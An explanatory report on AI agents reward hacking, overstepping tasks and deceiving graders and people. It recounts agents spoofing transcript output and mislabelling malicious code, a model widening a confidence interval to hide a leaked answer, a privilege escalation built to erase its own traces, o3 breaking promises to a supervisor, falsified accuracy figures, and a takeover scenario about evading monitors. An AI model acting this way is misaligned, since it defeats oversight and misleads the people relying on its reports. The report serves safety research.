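| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| A reporting tool | 15.0% |
| A written policy | 9.7% |
| A written policy and a reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. All the remaining cases came from two Gemini models, one of which cheated more than usual when it had only one of the two measures. The agents solved 52.5 percent of the problems with both measures and 50.6 percent with neither, so they were not just giving up. They also filed 154 reports, of which 153 correctly identified the fault, so they were not using the tool as an excuse.

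Agents expressed concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in about 44 percent of all runs, but they mentioned a problem in their final answer in only 12 percent, although doing so required no special tool. This suggests that many agents notice a broken task but do not report it because nothing in their situation encourages them to.

The instructions for the reporting tool also said that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so some of the improvement in the study may come from that advice. Gomez also left out six models that rarely cheated in the first place, so the starting rate of 23.6 percent is too high for models in general. The results come from only nine problems, all from competitive programming.

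Gomez changed only the agents' instructions and tools. OpenAI is trying to teach the same behaviour in training, with graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Rewarding every claim that a task is broken, whether or not it is true, would encourage false claims.

### Penalties for cheating

A developer can also subtract points whenever it detects a hack. *hacktrace* (2026) reports repeated training runs with and without such a penalty, using a detector that reads a model's internal activity as it writes code. The models could see some of the checks on their work but not others. Without the penalty, seven out of ten runs ended in hacking. The models in those seven runs passed the visible checks on at least 90 percent of problems, but passed all the checks on less than 2 percent. Of the other three runs, two collapsed, and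 one did not end in hacking but solved no problems.

The penalty helped in some runs. One model finished training honest and passed all the checks, including the hidden ones, on 38 percent of problems, far more than any model trained without the penalty. Another still learned to hack, and ended up passing the visible checks on 92 percent of problems but all the checks on only 7 percent. Judged by the visible checks alone, it would have looked more successful than the honest model. A penalty can therefore allow real skill to develop, but it did not do so reliably in these experiments.

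Penalising bad reasoning rather than bad actions can teach a model to hide its reasoning, so Anthropic treated it as a serious fault when it discovered that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. Anthropic also modified the detector it now uses in training to avoid encouraging models to evade detection.

### Limits in the system prompt

A limit in the system prompt doesn't change the trained model, so it is a good test of how fixed the habit is. When OpenAI added the system prompt and supporting software from its products to ExploitGym tasks, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

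OpenAI calls the experiments behind this figure preliminary, and its phrase "can fall" suggests that the drop is not always so large. The comparison is with the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from the instructions, which encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harm. The experiments also measured only attacks on infrastructure, and a model that leaves other systems alone could still cheat in quieter ways.

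The effect is far larger than the one Gomez measured for a brief instruction not to cheat, and METR found in 2025 that similar instructions made little difference to o3. All three cases involved different models and different kinds of cheating. An instruction may work better against breaking into another company, which a model has many other reasons to avoid, than against editing a faulty test.

If the result holds up, the training behind the attack created a tendency to break out that depended heavily on the setting. That is good news for people who use the model with OpenAI's instructions, but customers who write short prompts of their own may get less protection. Dubiński and colleagues found the same sort of dependence in models that looked safe until the prompt changed, so a low rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

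### The pause and the models that followed

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests that involve tools and use models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running them. OpenAI also said it was changing its training to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks, and to make models less likely to exploit weaknesses in graders.

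According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It had also found evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Anthropic took a similar but narrower step, pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

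OpenAI released the new model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's earlier tests of it on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoy targets that a model would reach only if it attacked the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, an automatic reviewer refused permission for an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal, although it could have done so by exploiting a badly configured system.

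This is a large improvement for tasks like those that caused the trouble in July. OpenAI ran the decoy test in a simulated environment without letting its safeguards intervene, so the result reflects the model's own behaviour. But OpenAI designed the test around an incident it had just studied and had concentrated its training on respect for security restrictions, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model treats limits that nobody has written down or tested.

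OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds evidence from more ordinary work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there, so some of the fall in flags could be due to monitors seeing less of the misbehaviour. The decoy test is less open to this explanation, because it counted what the models tried to do.

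The improvement did not carry over to the next version. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October to do more complex work with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

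OpenAI wrote in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in only 0.8 percent of cases in Gray Swan's comparison, came out that month.

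## How does this differ from deliberate deception?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more prone to deception than earlier models. Deception is a separate fault from overstepping a task, since an agent can break a rule openly and can also lie about work that broke no rule. To tell the cases apart, it helps to ask whether the system knows it is breaking a limit, whether it tries to mislead a person or an automated check, and whether it does so for an aim beyond the task.

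### Four kinds of behaviour

| Behaviour | Does it know the limit? | Does it try to create a false belief? | Is there an aim beyond the task? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open circumvention | Sometimes | No | No | A record of the breach, with no step that serves to hide it |
| Deception of a grader | Usually | Yes, in an automated check | No | A step that is useful only if the check misreads it |
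| Deception of a person | Usually | Yes, in a user, a colleague or an outsider | No | A misleading statement or omission that the agent's own record contradicts |
| Scheming | Yes | Yes, in the people in charge | Yes | Hidden effort towards a goal that does nothing for the task, or that continues after it |

The second question is what the system is trying to do, because a false result alone is weak evidence of deception. The digital organisms that stopped replicating under test produced a false measurement without trying to mislead anyone. A step that has no use except to mislead someone is much better evidence. Anthropic found such a step while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are short programs that automate work in an office document. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used"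 to true. The rest of the script never used the variable, so its only plausible purpose was to fool an automated check.

Scheming is the hardest to establish, because a model might write about a long-term goal it never acts on, or have one it never mentions. More convincing evidence would be an agent that gave up some of its score to pursue something else, or behaved differently whenever it thought nobody could see.

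### What the Hugging Face agents hid, and from whom

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was out of scope. They also put a lot of work into deception. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents in its transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with their own records. A looser count that included some other ways of interfering with the scorer came to about 50 percent.

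On 9 July, an agent announced that it had inserted a false line before a command's real result in its transcript. Early on 11 July, another agent found a way to suppress the real result. Later that morning, agents could make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain falsified commands or results.

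Every falsification METR found was a small, obvious test like this one, and the steps the agent took to set it up stayed visible in the transcript. METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. Agents also wanted to erase the record of when they first saw a calculated flag. They edited the log files they could reach, often while noting that the grader probably used a different copy. METR found no case up to 13 July in which an agent changed the real record after the fact.

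Whenever an agent explained why it wanted to alter its transcript, it said it wanted to fool the automated grader. The check the agents feared did not exist, so the plan could not have deceived anything, but the attempt was still deliberate. The agents did not alter their chains of thought, which described the plan in detail, and METR is not sure why. OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that graders ignore them. An agent worried about human investigators would have had good reason to hide its reasoning first.

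The agents also reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks at both companies. One planned to disguise a stolen login so that a scanner would not recognise it. Attempts to mislead people were much rarer. In the clearest cases, agents put harmless-sounding labels on harmful material, such as "Temporary CI network diagnostics" on code submitted to Hugging Face. Another agent with several stolen logins picked the one whose account looked most established, because the owner of a dataset would be more likely to approve its request. METR considers these relatively weak examples, but they still meet the definition of deceiving a person, and they occurred when a person might have blocked the agent.

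Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Staying silent is not necessarily deception, particularly for an agent with no user to talk to. But it means that the agents' frank reasoning was not honesty towards anyone, only a lack of effort to hide something they did not expect to affect their score.

The third question is less clear-cut, because many agents worked for something beyond their own task. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, yet some left scripts to report to the message board on how the grader behaved afterwards. One reasoned that it would never see the result but that leaving the script would be altruistic. Another agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for the sake of an experiment. It concluded "Sacrifice rational" because it thought its own chances were probably already near zero.

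This goes further than ordinary cheating, and some agents wrote more broadly about building abilities that might help their "peers". But the shared projects mostly had the same purpose as each agent's own task, which was to get past ExploitGym's grader, and there is little sign that the agents tried to hide this from OpenAI. Most of the behaviour is therefore best described as open circumvention combined with attempts to deceive a grader, plus a few attempts to deceive people.

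### METR's 44 incidents

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue METR compiled for its risk report on February and March 2026, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. It scores each one for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and for deception, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. These scores correspond roughly to the first two questions.

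Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is encouraging, but an agent that did erase its traces would be much less likely to end up in the catalogue.

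The figures also can't show how common deception is. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may mainly reflect how much it publishes. Claude Opus 4.7 did the finer scoring, although it was the agent in seven incidents.

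The catalogue has no score for the third question, but METR addresses it in its progress report. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

### A leaked answer and a wider interval

Thirteen of the 44 incidents come from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which also contains one of the best-documented attempts by a model to avoid suspicion. An earlier version of the model was told to estimate a number without reading certain database records, which contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from. Although it knew the exact figure, it deliberately widened the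 confidence interval, the range that shows how uncertain an estimate is, reasoning that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

Anthropic examined the model's internal activity with two tools. One detects "features", patterns of activity that researchers have matched to concepts, and the other, an activation verbalizer, describes the activity in sentences. No worrying features were active when the model wrote its search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and with having privileged information became strongly active. While the model was choosing the interval, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer's description included "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

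Such tools can produce misleading descriptions, but here the descriptions match what the model wrote and did. The model knew about the limit and tried to create a false belief, though nothing suggests it had an aim beyond the task. A false interval could mislead a human reader as easily as an automated grader, so the distinction between reader and grader hardly matters here.

Anthropic describes a second cover-up, in which the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The verbalizer's output described the same step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, earlier versions of the model tried to conceal actions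 they seemed to recognise as forbidden. Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model that tells the truth only because it expects a grader to reward truth will look exactly like an honest model until the grader rewards something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested four intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 in that situation. These versions came from a training run that focused on ability and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

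The researchers wrote thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers about what OpenAI's automated grader rewards and what other parties want, and trained the model on them. They could have put the same claims in the prompt, but the model might have disbelieved them or realised that it was being tested. They trained two copies of each version. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a behaviour *f* and the users prefer its opposite, while in the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. If *R* is how often a copy does *f*, the measure is

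*R*(grader wants *f*, users want the opposite) − *R*(grader wants the opposite, users want *f*).

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preferences over users' preferences. The documents have to describe both sets of preferences. If they covered only the grader's, the model might assume that users want the same thing and follow the grader's preferences in a sincere attempt to please users.

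The researchers started with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Training therefore seems to have made the models more sensitive to the grader in particular.

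A second experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete a piece of code. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
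|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in another test, where the model could succeed by falsifying reports to a regulator. In one selected transcript from the first test, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken promise as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would only run the tests on its code. It then made the promise, broke it and did not tell the supervisor.

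The late version had broken its promise at close to this 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents. Its behaviour changed greatly when it learned that the grader wanted honesty, but hardly at all when it learned that the grader wanted the task finished. So by default, the late version already acted much as if finishing the task was what mattered.

These results weaken the distinction between deceiving graders and deceiving people, because the model lied to a supervisor in order to satisfy a grader. They are also some of the best evidence against Turner's view that common training methods do not generally produce models that aim at reward. But the third question remains open. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both kinds behave alike while a grader is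 present. Without a grader, the first would have nothing to guide it, and the second would no longer have a reason to behave well.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack coding tests. On one choice of programming style, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders. The researchers also needed many attempts to get the method working, so a model that shows no effect may still try to satisfy graders.

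### What a chain of thought can show about motives

Much of the evidence about motives comes from what models wrote while they worked. In July, Anthropic relied on such writing to explain that Claude seemed to have attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

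Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, but the model's stated belief changed in ways that the evidence in front of it could not explain. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing a malicious package, it said they might in up to about 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never said so. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its answer was a private note that the operators would not read (27 percent, compared with 13 percent).

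When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model took back the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent at most when asked why it was continuing.

Anthropic also looked for doubts the model had not expressed. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of these (19 percent), a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words gave some indication that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions can contain fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

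The first question can therefore have an answer between yes and no. An agent that interprets every clue in the most convenient way may not know that it is breaking a limit, but only because it has reasoned badly. This can be as serious a problem for a monitor as a lie. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at risk.

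A chain of thought can also leave out something important. During training, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file is not the same as modifying it. It then reported that all five tests passed but did not mention the deletion. The model never wrote about being graded, but the activation verbalizer indicated that it was thinking about a grader during roughly 10 percent of the text. Anthropic did not test whether these thoughts affected the model's behavior.

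Mythos Preview's written reasoning is less trustworthy for another reason. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic's training accidentally took the chain of thought into account in about 8 percent of episodes. Such training can teach a model to hide its reasoning, so an innocent chain of thought is weaker evidence of innocent motives. An incriminating one is still strong evidence, because training gives a model little reason to invent bad intentions.

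In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents wrote openly about fooling the grader, so there is little doubt that they wanted to. The conclusion that they seldom wanted to fool people rests mainly on how rarely they wrote about it, which is weaker evidence. It is still stronger evidence than it would be for Mythos Preview, because OpenAI has a policy of not training on chains of thought. Experiments like those of Højmark and colleagues, which change what a model believes and then observe what it does, depend much less on what the model writes.

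### Does the difference in aim matter?

One view is that an agent's aim matters a great deal because it predicts what the agent will do when no task is at stake. An agent that cheats only to pass a test has no reason to continue once the test is over, or once it can stop without losing anything. In replays of one of Anthropic's incidents, a model given a penalty-free way to end the broken task always stopped within four turns of losing its target. When the replay started later, as the model was weighing whether its surroundings were real, it stopped within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. A scheming agent would have a reason to stay and look well behaved. If agents mostly cheat to complete the task, developers can make real progress by fixing impossible tasks and rewarding honest reports. Those measures would do little against an agent with a hidden goal, which might pass every test.

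Some evidence from training also suggests that cheating and deception are partly separate. Anthropic took transcripts in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the final model and an earlier version continue them. The earlier version had not gone through the later stages of training that teach a model how to behave. Cheating on tasks and overstepping their scope were much more common in the final model, while deception and concealment were slightly less common. If a single tendency caused all of these behaviours, they would probably have increased together. The comparison is imperfect, because the earlier version may have been imitating misbehaviour in the transcripts.

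Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, is much more pessimistic. In a personal commentary, she wrote that until then she and her colleagues had not seen agents try to cover up misbehaviour in sophisticated ways. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, but their methods altered transcripts that people would also read, including some that the investigators were using. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been much sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead.

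To Cotra, the attack seemed more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. In her scenario, agents first set up a hidden group of copies on the company's computers. They weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company hands over more of its work, the hidden group gradually gains control of how the company develops AI. Cotra expected agents to be capable of setting up such a group within about six months, which would be early 2027, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

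"More than halfway" is an impression, not a measurement, and it reflects the scale of the attack and the agents' cooperation as well as their deceptiveness. The falsified commands were easy to spot, and the agents failed to erase anything from the real record. In the spring, METR had concluded that agents could not hide a large unauthorised deployment from an active investigation. But one of its researchers, who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. A model's equivalent of those notes is its chain of thought, so detecting such plans depends heavily on models continuing to reason in text that people can read and trust.

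The more persuasive part of Cotra's argument, which does not depend on a takeover, is that fooling a grader and fooling a person take similar skills. Both require an agent to work out what the other side will check and then supply it. Agents have already used these skills on people who could stop them from getting a result. Mythos 5 used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept malicious code, and some coding agents told their users that a reviewer had approved work when no reviewer had. Training on hackable tasks has also led to sabotage that the training never rewarded.

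Some evidence suggests that agents treat people differently from programs. On the Hugging Face message board, a single objection stopped a plan to email a researcher, while dozens of agents kept testing ways to falsify transcripts. But this restraint was unreliable even within the same attack, where other agents put misleading labels on harmful code. An agent's aim helps predict what it will do when it has no task to complete, and so far there is little sign of agents pursuing hidden goals of their own. The aim does much less to protect a person whose approval the agent needs to finish a task.

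## Should it be expected to grow with the length of the task?

Violations should be expected to increase with task length, up to a point, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to break a limit. If nothing else changes, a larger share of long tasks should contain at least one violation. Most measurements also show more cheating on longer tasks, but those tasks were usually also harder to do or to check, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from length itself.

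"Length" can mean the time a task takes a person, the number of steps an agent takes, the reasoning tokens it uses or the size of the program it writes. These don't always increase together. METR's time horizon, for example, refers to human working time and, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out, does not measure how long the agent runs.

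### The chance at each step

Suppose an agent has the same small chance *p* of breaking a limit at every step, whatever happened earlier. Its chance of getting through *n* steps without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one violation is

*V*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In the table, *p* is 0.1 percent. The last column shows how often an agent would finish a task honestly if each step succeeded 99.5 percent of the time and any failure ruined the work.

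| Steps | At least one violation | At least one violation, if only a fifth of tasks are blocked | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.2% | 95% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.9% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 20% | Almost never |

While the risk is small, taking ten times as many steps brings nearly ten times the risk. The risk then grows more slowly, because most runs already contain a violation. An agent with a tenth of this per-step chance, *p*, would have a 9.5 percent risk over 1,000 steps, the same as the original agent has over 100. If developers can reduce *p* as fast as they lengthen tasks, the share of tasks with a violation need not grow.

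The third column applies if the agent breaks a limit only when the intended route is blocked. The curve then levels off at 20 percent, because the intended route is open in the other 80 percent of tasks and extra steps add no risk there.

However, an agent can also ruin a task through its own mistakes. If it gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time, it finishes most 100-step tasks but fewer than 1 percent of 1,000-step tasks. For that agent, a 1,000-step task resembles an impossible one, and many models cheat far more on impossible tasks. The share of blocked tasks would then grow with length too, and the 20 percent ceiling would no longer hold. Repairing mistakes greatly reduces this problem. If the agent repaired nine in ten of its failed steps, it would finish 61 percent of 1,000-step tasks.

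The model also assumes that every step offers a chance to break a limit. If a company requires approval only once, before it releases a program, a 1,000-step project offers no more chances to skip the approval than a 10-step one. And *p* may change during a run. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's system only after about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against its intended target, so repeated failure may have made it more likely to try other systems.

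### Chains of tasks

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching log files, speeding up a program and training a small prediction model. The models did some tasks separately and others in chains of up to seven, where each task needed the previous one's output. All of the tasks had an honest solution, unlike those in *ImpossibleBench*.

In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead looked through the task folder, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two calls. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the program that checked submissions and found that the program never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file in place of the model.

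Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks and rose moderately up to four. It jumped at five, where it averaged 8.1 percent, then stayed level or fell slightly at six and seven. If the chance of cheating were the same at every step, the rate would rise smoothly. Thaman attributes the jump to the kind of work involved. The agent can check its own output in the first four tasks of each chain, for instance by counting records, but the fifth is the first graded on something the agent can't see, such as hidden data or a memory limit that only the grader measures. If this is right, an agent is more likely to cheat when it can't tell whether its honest work is good enough, and a short task with a hidden check could be as risky as a long one.

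Longer chains also have more intermediate results that an agent can fake. The most common exploit in the chains was inventing an intermediate file to skip demanding earlier work, which is impossible in a chain of one task. Thaman found a similar but weaker trend in chains of very simple tasks, such as checking the format of a date, where the exploit rate at length five was 2.3 percent. This is some evidence that length matters even when each task is easy.

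The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, because each model attempted only five chains of each length, or 65 per length across all the models. A rate of 8.1 percent is therefore only about five chains.

### The same tasks made harder

A larger comparison in the same study comes closer to a controlled test of length. Each task had a standard version and a hard version with the same instructions, tools and shortcuts. The hard version took more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls compared with 12 for the standard version.

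Under the per-step model, an AI that cheats in a share *V* of standard runs should cheat in roughly 1 − (1 − *V*)^(23/12) of hard ones. The table compares this prediction with the rates Thaman measured.

| Model | Standard version | Predicted for hard version | Measured on hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
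| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |

The extra steps alone would account for about as much cheating as Thaman found in the models that cheated often, but for much less than Thaman found in the models that seldom cheated. Thaman suggests that safety training limits cheating only while the honest solution remains manageable.

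The evidence for that threshold is suggestive but weak. None of the increases from near zero is statistically reliable on its own. The two Claude models never cheated on the standard tasks in the test, but their true rate there could have been as high as 1.3 percent, which would predict 2.5 percent on the hard version. Still, all six models that started below 1 percent exceeded the prediction, which would be surprising if only the number of steps mattered.

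The close match for the other models could also be a coincidence. Besides adding steps, the hard versions had misleading files, up to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and extra hidden checks. Any of these could have increased cheating.

### Larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured task length by the size of the finished program. Its 30 tasks range from a small text parser, with about 1,500 lines of code in its reference version, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests that each cover one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping results, while a hidden test might require both at once.

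The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as

Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(hidden),

where *s* is the share of tests passed. They looked particularly at the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. It grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines, but on programs over 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning that an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. Code size is a crude predictor, however, and explained only about a fifth of the variation.

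Some of these gaps came from cheating. One agent was asked to build a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

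Most of the gaps had a more ordinary cause. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not share the information they needed to work together. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not deliberately cheating and that deliberate exploits were rare overall.

An honest programmer with limited skill would produce the same pattern, because a larger program has many more combinations of features that can fail even if every feature works alone. Ten features can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred in 4,950. The growing gap is a good reason not to trust visible tests on large projects, but it is weak evidence that agents try to cheat more on those projects, because the measure counts failures from incompetence as reward hacking.

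The researchers also showed the agents tests that combined features. In the database task, this cut the gap from 35 points to 9, so the agents apparently could combine features when the tests required it. In the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. It barely changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents couldn't combine the features there.

The compiler case shows another way a longer effort can lead to cheating. The agent worked inside a search program that generated many versions and favoured those with the best visible scores. An earlier version was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it for the lookup table. If each version has a small chance of being a high-scoring cheat, a search that always keeps the highest scorer becomes more likely to end with a cheat the longer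 it runs, even if the agent's own tendency to cheat never changes. In the experiments, further searching did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and the worst gaps often grew.

### What a share of successes can hide

METR's figure for long tasks counts actual cheating, so incompetence does not confound it. METR assessed four companies' models in early 2026 and found that the agent had cheated in at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more.

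However, this is a share of successes, which can rise even if the rate of cheating stays the same. Suppose an agent cheats in 5 percent of its runs, and all of those runs count as successes. If it succeeds honestly in another 60 percent, cheating accounts for 5 of every 65 successes, or 8 percent. If honest success falls to 10 percent on longer tasks and the agent still cheats in 5 percent of runs, cheating accounts for 5 of every 15 successes, or 33 percent.

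By the same arithmetic, METR's finding that 16 percent of successes were cheats could reflect very different rates of successful cheating. If honest work succeeded in half of the runs, about 9.5 percent of all runs would have been successful cheats. If it succeeded in a tenth, about 1.9 percent would have been. Neither figure includes failed attempts to cheat, which METR had found to be common in its tests of o3.

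Someone deciding whether to accept finished work still needs to know what share of apparent successes are false. That share can rise on long tasks even if agents cheat no more often. To find out whether length makes agents more likely to cheat, researchers need the share of all runs, including failures, in which agents cheated.

### Tasks that take people weeks

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted cheating attempts in all runs, including failed ones. Their 20 tasks would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours each, and include rebuilding the workplace chat service Slack and translating a large program into another programming language. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, or 1,300 runs in total. A language model read each transcript for signs of cheating.

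Agents took at least one step towards cheating in 13.8 percent of runs, and in 10.2 percent they submitted work that contained a clear attempt to bypass the grader. None of these 132 submissions earned reward. The researchers had used another agent to search for loopholes before the test and combined several kinds of checks. Strong checks can therefore stop cheating from earning reward even on very long tasks, though they did not stop agents from trying. The researchers warn that their audit would miss cheating that left no trace.

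None of the successful runs here involved cheating, but 13.8 percent of all runs included an attempt. A developer who looked only at successful runs would have missed the behaviour.

Bypass rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in one run out of 200 and MiniMax M2.7 in none out of 100. All of them faced the same 20 tasks, so task length cannot explain the difference.

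These runs also show why run length is a poor measure for this purpose. GPT-5.5 used a median of about 0.4 million tokens with one agent program and 4.8 million with another. In a sample of failed runs, cheating was the main cause of failure in 57 percent of those with the first program and 24 percent of those with the second. The two programs differ in other ways, but cheating may partly explain the shorter runs, because an agent that fakes its result early can skip the rest of the work. A study that compares short and long runs could therefore make length look safer than it is.

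Honest work often deteriorated on long runs. Agents got stuck repeating the same tool call, in one case 877 times in a row. With Anthropic's Claude Code software, the success rate was 41.9 percent in runs with little repetition and 3.2 percent in those with the most. No combination of model and software succeeded in more than 30 percent of its runs overall. This fits the idea that a very long task can become practically impossible for an agent, although most agents that reached that point in these runs ran out of time or submitted work that failed, rather than cheating.

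### Long sessions and large budgets

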